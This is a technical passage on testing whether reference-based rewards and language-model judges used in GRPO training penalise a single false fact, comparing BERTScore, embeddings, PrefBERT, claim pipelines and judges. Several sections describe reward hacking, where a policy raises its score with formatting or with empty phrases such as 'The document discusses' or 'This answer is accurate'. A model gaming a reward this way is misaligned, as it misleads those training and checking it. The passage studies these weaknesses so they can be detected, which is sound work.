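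Ouf and colleagues chose BERT-base because its scores were the most spread out, and they set aside RoBERTa-large because unrelated meanings still scored 81. But GRPO ignores the level of the scores, so a reward should be judged by how much a change of meaning lowers the score compared with a change of wording. With RoBERTa-large, a paraphrase lowers the score by 3 points and a different meaning lowers it by another 15, a ratio of five to one. The ratio is about two to one with BERT-base and slightly less than one to one with DeBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large could therefore be the best reward of the three, although averages over 20 pairs don't show how much individual scores vary within each group.

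None of the groups contains a version with only one fact changed. The minimal changes are meant to keep the meaning, and the different-meaning versions replace most of the story. The test shows that BERTScore can distinguish a paraphrase from a statement about something else, which is much easier than detecting one wrong detail. Ouf and colleagues then counted any story scoring at least 0.9 as faithful. A long answer with a single false word would probably reach that score easily.

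### Numbers

Two studies of whole-text embeddings focus on numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company. In the right answer an investor has a 20% stake, and in the wrong one the stake is 5%. An embedding model is correct if it places the question closer to the right answer than to the wrong one.

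The 13 models tested were correct 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older BERT-type models averaged 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers like 0.8 but exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers. The best single result was 74.2%, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers like 0.8.

This task is harder than a near-copy test in one respect, because the model has to place "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%. The 54% figure is evidence that the vectors carry little information about how large a number is, and so about how serious an error is. An embedding reward might still do better than chance on wrong numbers in a near-copy test, where the reference contains the correct number and the reward only has to detect that the digits match.

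Opitz and Michail studied this second problem by checking whether models gave closer quantities closer vectors. For example, a model earned a point if it rated "2 meters" as more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The 24 models ranked 68% of such comparisons correctly on average, and the best ranked 75%. Guessing would give 50%. Larger and newer models were not clearly better.

For most of the models, similarity depended more on how the numbers look than on how large they are. The two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely both gave 2.5 meters a higher similarity to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, presumably because "2.5" and "7.5" both end in ".5". In an answer about medicine, tripling a dose from 2.5 mg to 7.5 mg could therefore lower the similarity score less than rounding it to 3 mg.

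They also tried to fix this by fitting a simple regression that gave more weight to the parts of the vectors that best predicted the true distances. On new phrases, this raised the share of correct rankings only from 66.9% to 68.4%, so the weakness apparently doesn't come only from how cosine similarity weights the numbers in the vector.

The same weakness can lower the scores of correct answers. The embeddings barely captured that "five meters" and "5 meters" are the same length, and they often did not place equal lengths in different units close together. If a tester changes "2 hours" to "two hours" as a harmless edit, the score may drop more than it would for a false number in the original format. That result still counts against the reward, but it belongs in a separate row of the results, because a test made up of such edits would exaggerate how badly the reward handles ordinary synonyms.

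Measurement phrases are also only two or three words long, so the number makes up a large part of the text. In a full answer, the surrounding words would dilute the number's effect further.

The number edits in a test should therefore include some false values that look like the original, such as 1952 in place of 1922, and some that look different, such as 1890. If the reward penalizes only the second kind, it is probably responding to how the digits look.

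### One sentence with and without "not"

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem with negation. A 44-word sentence from a US government document says that additional funding may be available for an academic grant program. Adding "very well" after "may" gives a similarity of 0.96 to the original under SONAR, a sentence-embedding model. Adding "not" instead gives 0.98, so the negated sentence is closer to the original than the emphatic one.

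The two edits differ in size, so this result doesn't establish a failed near-copy test. "Very well" adds two words and lowers the similarity by 0.04, while "not" adds one word and lowers it by 0.02, which is the same drop per word. With properly matched edits, the result would be close to a tie. The example is also logically flawed, because if nobody knows whether the money will come, both versions are true: funding may be available, and it may not be. A clear negation needs a definite statement, such as "eating too much sugar does not cause it" in the diabetes answer.

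A larger experiment by Kersting and colleagues is more favorable to embeddings. They took pairs of neighboring sentences from US federal regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence with either slightly different wording or an opposite or distorted meaning. As a baseline for their own method, they measured the cosine distance from each rewritten pair to the nearest original pair. They tuned the cut-offs so that the baseline classified about half the cases. It wrongly flagged only 6 of 10,606 faithful rewrites, but it missed 1,185 of 4,751 altered ones, or 25%.

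So the embeddings did separate many false sentences from true ones. However, the instructions required the faithful rewrites, but not the altered ones, to stay very close to the original wording. One altered sentence describes an ordinary fee rule in terms of "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances". The baseline's scores may therefore reflect the extra rewording as much as the false meaning. Comparing faithful and altered versions with the same number of changed words would separate the two effects.

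### When counting words works better

Embedding similarity doesn't always work better than word overlap. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) compared several similarity scores for a reward in which a small language model reads an answer and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the similarity between the guessed instruction and the real one, on the theory that a bad answer leads to a bad guess.

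The table shows how often this reward picked the best of four answers, averaged over four small models. Random guessing would pick the best answer 25% of the time.

| Similarity score | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Whole-text embedding from RoBERTa-large | 27.7% |

The shared-word score is almost the same as ROUGE-1, but it first removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Its lead over BERTScore is small. Accuracy with the shared-word score varied by about two percentage points from run to run, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. The whole-text embedding is about ten points behind, which is much harder to attribute to chance. However, RoBERTa-large is a weak example of a whole-text embedding model because its developers didn't train it contrastively to compare whole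 texts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that embedding similarity stays too high when names change. They give the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have high embedding similarity although an instruction about one is very different from an instruction about the other. They add that shared words are a more stable measure because instructions are short.

Both reasons limit how far the result applies to long answers. The scores compared instructions with other instructions, not answers with reference answers. Two correct answers to the same question can share few words over several paragraphs, so BERTScore's tolerance for synonyms is more useful there. The reason about names probably still applies to long answers, since a wrong city changes one fact in an answer too.

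### Training a scorer on human-style ratings

Cosine similarity applies a fixed rule to every difference between two texts. A developer can instead train a network to compare an answer with its reference and predict how good the answer is. PrefBERT, the small scoring network that Li and colleagues used in their GRPO experiments, works this way.

PrefBERT has 150 million parameters. It takes the reference and the answer as input, joined by a separator, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The input doesn't include the question. Li and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

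The examples come from two collections, Prometheus-preference and MOCHA. The answers in Prometheus-preference are mostly long and are rated on qualities such as adaptive communication and emotional intelligence, while those in MOCHA are rated on overall correctness.

PrefBERT has an advantage in reading both texts at once. BERTScore and whole-text embeddings encode the answer and the reference separately, then compare the vectors. PrefBERT processes "1922" in one text together with "1952" in the other, so it could in principle learn to penalize such a mismatch heavily. Entailment models, which predict whether one text supports another, usually read both texts together for the same reason. Whether PrefBERT has learned this depends on its training examples. MOCHA's correctness ratings may have taught it something similar, but ratings of emotional intelligence probably did not.

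PrefBERT did much better than BERTScore as a training reward. The table shows the average grades, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4 gave to two Qwen2.5 models. GRM is a reward model with 3 billion parameters that uses no reference answer.

| Reward used in training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
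| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Training on BERTScore lowered the grades of both models, and it lowered the smaller model's grades more than training on ROUGE-L did. BERTScore's tolerance for paraphrase was therefore not enough to make it a good reward here.

GPT-4's grades need to be checked against human ratings because language-model graders tend to prefer long answers. The model trained on GRM averaged 710 words per answer, compared with 258 for the one trained on PrefBERT and 194 for the untrained model. Four of the paper's authors therefore rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The 3B model trained on GRM averaged 2.55, compared with 3.21 for the untrained model and 3.23, 3.31 and 3.36 for the models trained on BERTScore, ROUGE-L and PrefBERT.

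PrefBERT's lead is small by that measure, but its printed average of 3.36 is probably wrong, because its scores on the three datasets are all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The difference is clearer in the share of answers rated 4 or higher, which is 51.0% for PrefBERT, 37.8% for the untrained model and about 41.5% for BERTScore and ROUGE-L.

These results reflect the raters' judgments of overall quality. The raters could consider factual accuracy but did not score it separately. In 26 cases where raters preferred the PrefBERT-trained model to the untrained one, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better instruction following, tone and fluency. The trained model also used formatting such as headings and lists in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training, and the raters often found such answers easier to read.

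None of the main experiments tests whether PrefBERT gives a lower score when one fact in an answer becomes false. The improvements from training with it don't show this either, because a reward could produce all of them without penalizing a wrong date. Running the six versions through PrefBERT would be a useful check before using it for factual answers, and it takes very little computing time for a network of this size.

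An exact copy of the reference always gets the maximum cosine similarity, but a learned scorer such as PrefBERT may rate another version above it. The tester should check for this before interpreting the other scores. Because the trained model picked up so much formatting, it would also be worth adding a version that arranges the reference's exact words as a bulleted list. If the list format raises the score by more than a false fact lowers it, the policy can gain more from formatting than from getting the fact right.

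## Scoring the versions with a language-model judge

A language model can distinguish a false replacement, such as "liver" for "pancreas", from a harmless one, such as "kills" for "destroys", which formulas that count words can't do. Whether the reward reflects the difference depends on the judging criteria in the prompt and how fine the scoring scale is.

### A false near-copy under three designs

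Take the false version of the diabetes answer, which places the insulin-making cells in the liver and otherwise repeats the 103-word reference exactly.

The simplest prompt shows the judge the reference answer and one version of it, and asks how similar they are, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10. The false near-copy differs from the reference by one word, so 9 or 10 would be a sensible score. The full rewording keeps every fact but changes most of the words, so 7 or 8 would be sensible. With these scores, the judge would follow the prompt correctly and still rank a false answer above a true one.

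A better prompt has the judge rate whether the answer is correct, using the reference as the standard. Gharsallah and colleagues' prompt gives the judge the question, the answer and a reference that counts as a 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. A 5 means the answer is entirely accurate and complete, a 4 means it has very minor omissions or imprecisions, a 3 means it is mostly correct with some inaccuracies, and a 2 means it has misleading statements that affect its quality.

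Under this prompt, the false diabetes answer should lose at least one point and the harmless edit should lose none. But no level describes an otherwise perfect answer that is wrong on the point the question asks about. A judge could reasonably give it a 4, a 3 or a 2. If the judge gives it a 4, the false answer ties with a true one that merely leaves out a symptom.

A claim pipeline uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into single claims, then checks each claim against the other text, instead of asking for an overall score. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, computes its factual correctness score this way.

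The checking step tests for entailment by comparing a premise with a claim and labeling the claim as supported, contradicted, or neither. For example, "The cells are in the pancreas" supports "the pancreas contains the cells", contradicts "the cells are in the liver", and neither supports nor contradicts "the disease often starts in childhood". RAGAS uses a large language model for this step, but a much smaller network trained only on entailment can also do it.

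Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports. The final score is usually F1. The diabetes reference splits into about 14 claims, including one that the destroyed cells are in the pancreas. If every check comes out as intended, the results are those in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows show correct answers that lose credit.

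| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless edit | 14/14 | 14/14 | 1.00 |
| One-fact change | 13/14 | 13/14 | 0.93 |
| Full rewording | 14/14 | 14/14 | 1.00 |
| Reworded one-fact change | 13/14 | 13/14 | 0.93 |
| Full rewording without thirst and tiredness | 12/12 | 12/14 | 0.92 |
| Full rewording, three claims wrongly rejected | 11/14 | 14/14 | 0.88 |

The pipeline passes all three comparisons in the near-copy test. The error lowers the score by 0.07 in either wording, the harmless edit leaves it unchanged, and the correct rewording scores higher than the false near-copy.

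However, all claims count equally. An answer that omits two symptoms scores slightly below one that locates the disease in the wrong organ, although the second error is more serious. The penalty for one wrong claim also shrinks as the answer gets longer, to about 0.007 for a 1,000-word answer with 140 claims. That is still larger than the 0.001 penalty on ROUGE-1, and harmless changes of wording no longer change the score by a comparable amount.

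The last row of the table shows a possible result from a strict entailment model. The rewording has "glucose" in three places where the reference has "sugar". Glucose is only one kind of sugar, so a strict model could classify those three claims as unsupported by the reference. The rewording, though correct, would then score 0.88, below the false near-copy.

True information that isn't in the reference causes a similar problem. If an answer adds that the disease often starts in childhood, the entailment label is "neither", and a pipeline that counts only supported claims treats the addition as an error. Pipelines can also miss bad writing. A language model can often recover the claims from a text that ends in fragments, so the unreadable version of an answer could score close to 1.

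### How a single error disappears from the score

Rescaling a five-point scale to run from 0 to 1 leaves gaps of 0.25 between scores, so an error too small to lower the score by a whole point doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the policy writes three correct answers and one false one. If the judge gives all four a 5, the GRPO update is zero. If it gives the false answer a 4 instead, that answer's normalized advantage is −1.73 and the others' is +0.58. A small change in the wording of the judge's prompt can therefore determine whether there is a strong training signal or none.

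*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges miss errors. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and produced damaged versions of its answers, which graduate students checked. The test set, FBI, has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless rewrites. Of the damaged answers, 483 contain a factual error, such as a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed statement or a missing fact.

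In the best-known result, judges missed the damage in more than half of cases on average. That average covers spelling mistakes and ignored formatting instructions as well as false facts, and most of the judge prompts included no reference answer. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results on factual errors and harmless rewrites.

| Prompt | Factual errors not penalized | Harmless rewrites not penalized |
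|---|---|---|
| Score only, no reference | 67% | 83% |
| Explanation and score, no reference | 54% | 71% |
| Explanation and score with a rubric, no reference | 73% | 96% |
| Explanation and score with a reference | 11% | 63% |

A good judge would have a low number in the middle column and a high one in the right column. In the first three rows, "not penalized" means that the edit left the score unchanged. In the last row, it means that the edited answer got a perfect score.

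Supplying a reference helped far more than any other change to the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo still gave full marks to one in nine answers with a factual error, even though the correct text was in its prompt. It also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless rewrites.

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that, without a reference, simple prompts detect errors better than prompts with a rubric. The right-hand column makes this doubtful. Removing the rubric lowered the scores of more false answers, but also of more harmless rewrites. The gap between the two columns is 17 points for the explanation prompt and 23 points with the rubric, so the rubric prompt was slightly better at distinguishing the two. (The comparison is rough, because the harmless rewrites come from all kinds of tasks.)

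The rubric prompt also used a scale from 1 to 3, which is probably why so few edits of either kind changed the score. A scale from 1 to 5 improved detection slightly.

Doddapaneni and colleagues found that the judge sometimes detected an error without changing the score. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo look for any mention of a mistake in the judge's explanations for cases where the damaged answer had tied with the original. Even counting these mentions, most of the damage remained undetected. A tester should therefore read a sample of explanations for tied pairs. If they describe the error correctly, the scoring instructions are probably at fault. If they don't, changing the scale won't help much.

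Other judges' results show why the share of missed errors is misleading on its own. With a reference, Llama 3 70B rarely gave full marks to any answer. It gave them to only 1% of answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers, had the opposite problem. It gave full marks to 62% of the versions with factual errors and only 38% of the harmless rewrites. Many of the harmless rewrites paraphrased the whole answer, while the factual errors were mostly small edits. A judge that gives more credit for matching words than for correct facts would produce this pattern, though the different mix of tasks may also have contributed.

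### Judges and pipelines on 500 graded answers

Gharsallah and colleagues compared correctness judges with claim pipelines on their 100 answers, each in five versions: a light paraphrase and four increasingly false texts. They used Kendall's tau and Pearson correlation to measure how consistently the score fell as the damage increased. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, and is −1 if more damage always means a lower score and 0 if there is no relation. Pearson correlation also measures how close the decline is to a straight line.

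| Method | Model | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| Claim pipeline (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claim pipeline with entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
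| Claim pipeline with entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Every pipeline did better than every judge. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups, so the choice of language model can't explain the whole difference. It reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 in a pipeline where it only split the texts into claims for a small entailment model to check. The 95% confidence intervals for these two figures don't overlap.

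The finer scale may account for part of the improvement. A judge has only five possible scores for five versions, so a single tie or misplaced score matters, while a pipeline can produce many values between 0 and 1. The test also suits pipelines particularly well, because each level adds a similar number of false phrases and a pipeline counts false claims. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, close to the 20% of facts that the corruptions left intact.

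A near-copy test instead measures whether one false fact lowers the score at all. Suppose a judge gives the paraphrase and the mildest false version a 5 each, then gives the others 4, 3 and 2. The judge has missed the first error completely, but nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is tied. Kendall's tau is −0.90 or −0.95, depending on how the formula treats ties, which is about as good as the pipelines.

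Another judge might give the paraphrase a 5 and every false version a 1. Its score drops at the first error, but its tau is only −0.40 or −0.63 because it doesn't distinguish bad answers from worse ones. If the first error is in a key fact, this judge would be the better reward for factual training.

Gharsallah and colleagues plot average scores by level but don't report how often each method scored the paraphrase above the mildest false version. Their data and code are public, so a tester could calculate that rate. It would need careful interpretation, since the mildest version doesn't always falsify a key fact. The paraphrases are close to the original wording, so the experiment doesn't test whether a pipeline recognizes the same claim in very different words.

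All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and five have 24 billion parameters or fewer. Gharsallah and colleagues also note that they did not thoroughly test models that reason step by step before answering. The table is therefore better evidence about the two designs than about what the best current judges can do.

### Correct answers that lose credit

Claim pipelines are only as reliable as their checking step, and several studies have found that the results of automatic fact checkers change with wording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of these. These checkers compare a summary with its source document, not with a reference answer, but most use entailment or something similar.

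GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that should preserve the facts. It paraphrased the summary, simplified it, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, added logically equivalent negations, shortened it, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. The table shows average scores for summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, where the changes were largest.

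| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Shortened | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

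Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by more than a quarter, although no fact had changed. It barely affected the scores from MiniCheck, a language model trained to check single sentences against a source. The choice of checker can therefore determine whether a pipeline scores reworded answers fairly.

Averages can also hide instability. SummaC-ZS, which applies an entailment model to pairs of sentences, had almost the same average score before and after paraphrasing because increases for some summaries offset decreases for others. But when Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, SummaC-ZS was among the least stable checkers on the legal summaries. A tester should therefore look at the spread of these changes as well as their average.

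The negated rewrites had by far the largest effect, lowering MiniCheck from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval from 0.82 to 0.39. These drops may be partly justified. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this high rate to checking sentences one at a time. But their printed example changes a claim that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a claim that they do not. The new claim is false, so a checker should penalize it.

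The stress test probably overstates the problem for rewards that use a reference answer. The court judgments averaged almost 11,000 tokens, so most of the checkers could score a summary sentence only after a program had found a few relevant passages, and paraphrasing the sentence can change which passages it finds. A reference answer of a few hundred words doesn't require this search. The study also didn't test versions with a false fact, so it can't show whether a paraphrase lowers the score more than an error does.

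Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared how corrections and harmless rewrites affect factuality checkers' scores. They took summaries containing errors, each with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible, and had GPT-4 produce harmless rewrites. Some checkers' scores changed more with the harmless rewrites than with the corrections, and SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise at all when the errors were corrected. A GPT-4o-mini judge, simply prompted to rate consistency with the source, did much better. It consistently scored the corrected version higher, and its scores changed little with the wording.

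They also trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as word overlap. Every checker, including GPT-4o-mini, was less accurate on the summaries that the classifier had confidently misjudged. False near-copies and correct rewordings are also difficult because their wording suggests the wrong verdict. A judge may therefore be less accurate in a near-copy test than on an ordinary mix of answers.

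### Sentences that add nothing

A policy can also raise its reward by adding text with no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace searched high-scoring summaries for common phrases and found "the document discusses" among them. They appended this phrase to other summaries and, in a separate test, appended a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document.

For most of the specialized checkers, either addition raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one example, adding "The document discusses" to the end of the claim that water has a "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49. In another, adding a sentence that said the summary was accurate raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples because they were striking, so the averages are a better guide to the usual effect.

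GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed. This is an important advantage of a prompted judge, because training would reinforce any phrase that raised the score. Other phrases might still raise GPT-4o-mini's scores, since the search covered only short phrases common in high-scoring summaries.

Splitting an answer into claims may not protect a pipeline from empty sentences such as "This answer is accurate." If the splitting step drops such a sentence, it never reaches the checker, but if the step keeps it as a claim, an entailment model could accept it, which would raise the precision. Testers can check this by adding the sentence to the false near-copy and scoring it again. The test is also worth running with a correctness judge, since it takes only one extra version per item.

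### When the judge relies on its own knowledge

A language-model judge has usually learned a lot about the subject before it receives the reference. This helps with the diabetes answer, because almost any model has learned that the pancreas makes insulin. It causes problems when the reference contains a fact the model hasn't learned or has learned wrongly.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with altered Wikipedia articles. For each article, they had a true claim, a false claim, and a rewritten version of the article that supported the false claim. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each claim agreed with the article it was given. It scored the unsupported claim higher 0.2% of the time with the genuine articles and 3.1% of the time with the altered ones. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with the altered articles.

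So GPT-4o-mini usually followed the text it was given, but less reliably when that text contradicted what it had learned in training. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives an example of a judge model relying on a false belief from training. The question asks which North African country has a plain green flag. The expected answer is Libya, but the candidate answer was Chad. Without search results, Qwen3-14B accepted Chad and described its flag as a solid green rectangle. Given search results about Libya's flag, it changed its verdict.

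A reference answer should help in the same way, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In the paper, the judge still got some verdicts wrong after the search, even when the results contained the relevant evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* is about this kind of failure in judges that have a reference answer.

To check for the problem, a tester can change "pancreas" to "liver" in the reference and score the original and false answers against the altered version. A judge that follows the reference will give the liver answer the higher score. If the pancreas answer still scores higher, the judge is relying on what it learned in training. That does no harm for well-known facts, but it suggests that the reference may not help with obscure or recent ones. The test set should therefore include facts that the judge is unlikely to have learned, because it could otherwise pass by answering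 the questions without the reference.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges still make serious mistakes in published examples. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests language models on legal work, describes a ruling about a mortgage contract in which the Korean Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. Qwen3.5-9B accepted another summary that had the right conclusion but left out why the lower court was wrong.

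*RankJudge* (2026) compares 21 judges on pairs of conversations, with a flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. In one pair, a user asks how the two parts of Monsanto's business are connected, and the flawed conversation has an evasive reply. All 21 judges named evasion as the flaw, but four chose the wrong conversation. This resembles the FBI cases in which an explanation mentioned an error but the score did not reflect it. In another pair, the five most advanced judges all identified the flaw, and even the weakest of the 21 chose the right conversation.

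These are individual cases, and evasion isn't a factual error, so they don't show how often a current judge misses one false fact in a long answer. The strongest models of 2026 probably miss far fewer than GPT-4-Turbo did in 2024, but developers may not use them as judges. A training run with 10,000 questions and 16 answers to each needs 160,000 scores per pass through the data, which makes a small, cheap model attractive.

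Developers often validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), a judge agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on the accuracy of sampled answers (kappa 0.936). However, the comparison excluded any of the 100 sampled answers on which the two annotators disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. A random sample may also include few long answers with just one false fact, so a judge could reach this level of agreement and still fail a near-copy test.

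As with BLEU, the judge's settings should match the training run, with the same model, prompt and scale. If the judge samples its output, it may give the same text different scores on different runs. Scoring each version several times shows whether a gap between the scores of the true and false answers is larger than this variation.

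## Deciding whether a reward passes, and repairing one that fails

Whether a reward passes depends on the average score gap between true and false answers, how often the true answer scores higher, and how large the penalty for an error is compared with the ordinary variation in scores among correct answers. The average gap isn't enough on its own, because the same gap can be decisive for one reward and trivial for another.

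### Pair accuracy and the penalty ratio

Pair accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the correct version scores higher than the false one. The tester computes it for each of the three comparisons: harmless edit against one-fact change, full rewording against one-fact change, and full rewording against reworded one-fact change.

The test needs a rule for scoring ties. Deviyani and Diaz count a tie as a failure, and they point out that ROUGE-1 then gets 0% when the only damage is two swapped words, because it ignores word order. A reward that always preferred the false version would also get 0%, although it would do far more harm in training. If each tie counts as half a win instead, ROUGE-1 gets 50% and the harmful reward still gets 0%. Judges with five-point scales produce so many ties that the tester should also report wins, ties and losses separately.

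The penalty ratio shows whether the reward responds to the error or only to the edit:

penalty ratio = (exact copy − one-fact change) ÷ (exact copy − matched harmless edit)

The tester averages each penalty over all items before dividing by the harmless penalty, which is often close to zero on a single item. ROUGE and BLEU have a ratio of about 1. A good judge may not penalize harmless edits at all, which leaves the ratio undefined, so the tester can only report the two penalties side by side.

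The ratio is a useful check on pair accuracy. If a false fact always lowers the reward by 0.011 and a harmless edit always lowers it by 0.010, pair accuracy is 100%, but the ratio is only 1.1. Nearly all of the penalty for a false fact is then for changing the text at all.

### Comparing the penalty with the wording spread

*DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, turns the reward r of each answer into an advantage A, which sets how strongly training pushes that answer up or down:

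A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The division preserves only relative gaps within the group, so a penalty of 0.01 is large if the other answers' rewards differ by 0.002 and small if they differ by 0.06.

To find out which it is, the tester needs the wording spread. With five correct rewordings of each reference, the tester takes the variance of their scores within each question, averages these variances over all questions, and takes the square root. Then:

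relative penalty = (full rewording − reworded one-fact change) ÷ wording spread

This figure probably makes the reward look better than it is. The policy's correct answers vary more than rewordings that all contain the same facts, because they also differ in length and in which details they include. If the policy is available, the tester should repeat the calculation with the spread among the policy's correct answers.

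*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that pair accuracy alone can't identify a good reward. A reward that ranks every pair correctly can still train a model arbitrarily slowly if it barely separates the answers the model is likely to write. A reward can also separate one model's answers well and another's badly, so a test result for one model may not apply to the next. The proofs cover training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. That division enlarges small differences between rewards, whether they come from wording or from facts.

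Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny score differences between correct answers. Suppose four correct answers score 0.981, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.979. GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.4 and the last −1.4, purely because of wording. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes the division because it gives more weight to questions whose rewards barely vary. *OR Else* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the denominator. With a minimum of 0.01, the two advantages shrink to +0.1 and −0.1. Under either variant, the raw size of the rewards matters again, so the tester should compute advantages with the formula that the training run will use.

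### A worked example

In this example, we assume that a false fact lowers the reward by 0.01, the ROUGE-1 penalty in a 100-word answer, and that the wording spread is 0.06. The tester picks one correct and one false answer to the same question, each in its own wording.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false answers, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.06 × √2, or 0.085. The correct answer scores higher with this probability:

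Φ(0.01 ÷ (0.06 × √2)) = Φ(0.118) ≈ 0.55

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The reward ranks the correct answer first about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Yet the same reward could reach 100% if the tester compared each correct rewording only with its twin, the text that differs only in the false fact. Twins share the same wording otherwise, so even a tiny penalty for the error decides every pair. Comparing twins therefore shows whether the reward detects the error at all. To find out whether the penalty is large enough to matter in training, the tester should also compare each correct rewording with the false versions of the other rewordings. Five rewordings give five twin pairs and 20 of these crossed pairs per question.

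### How many pairs a verdict needs

With 200 crossed pairs, each from a different question, the standard error of a 55% result is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200), or 0.035. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so the tester can't rule out that the reward does no better than chance.

The next table shows how many pairs the tester needs for an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely above 50%. The probabilities come from the same formula as the worked example.

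| Relative penalty | Chance that the correct answer scores higher | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 54.7% | about 890 |
| 0.36 | 60% | about 190 |
| 0.74 | 70% | about 50 |
| 1.19 | 80% | about 20 |

These numbers assume independent pairs, but pairs from the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If results within a question have a correlation of 0.5, 200 pairs from 40 questions give only as much information as about 67 independent pairs, and the interval widens to about 12 points on either side. The tester should therefore add new questions before writing more versions of old ones.

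The tester can get a precise estimate with less work by measuring the penalty and the spread separately. Suppose there are 200 questions with five rewordings each, and one twin pair per question for measuring the penalty. If the penalty averages 0.01 and has a standard deviation of 0.01 between questions, the standard error of the average is 0.0007. The error in the spread is about 2.5%. Putting both into the formula gives an interval of roughly 54% to 55%, far narrower than the one from counting wins. This method only works if the scores are close to normally distributed, so the tester should check that the crossed pairs give a compatible result.

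### Breaking the results down

An overall figure can hide a type of error that the reward handles badly. For example, a reward that gets 75% on 200 pairs might get 90% on the 150 pairs with a wrong name or number, but only 30% on the 50 pairs with swapped roles or a missing "not". The reward would appear to pass, but a policy that tends to swap roles would learn to do so more often. Deviyani and Diaz make the same point with two invented metrics that both average 0.7 across three settings. One scores 0.7 in every setting, while the other scores 0.9 in two and 0.3 in the third.

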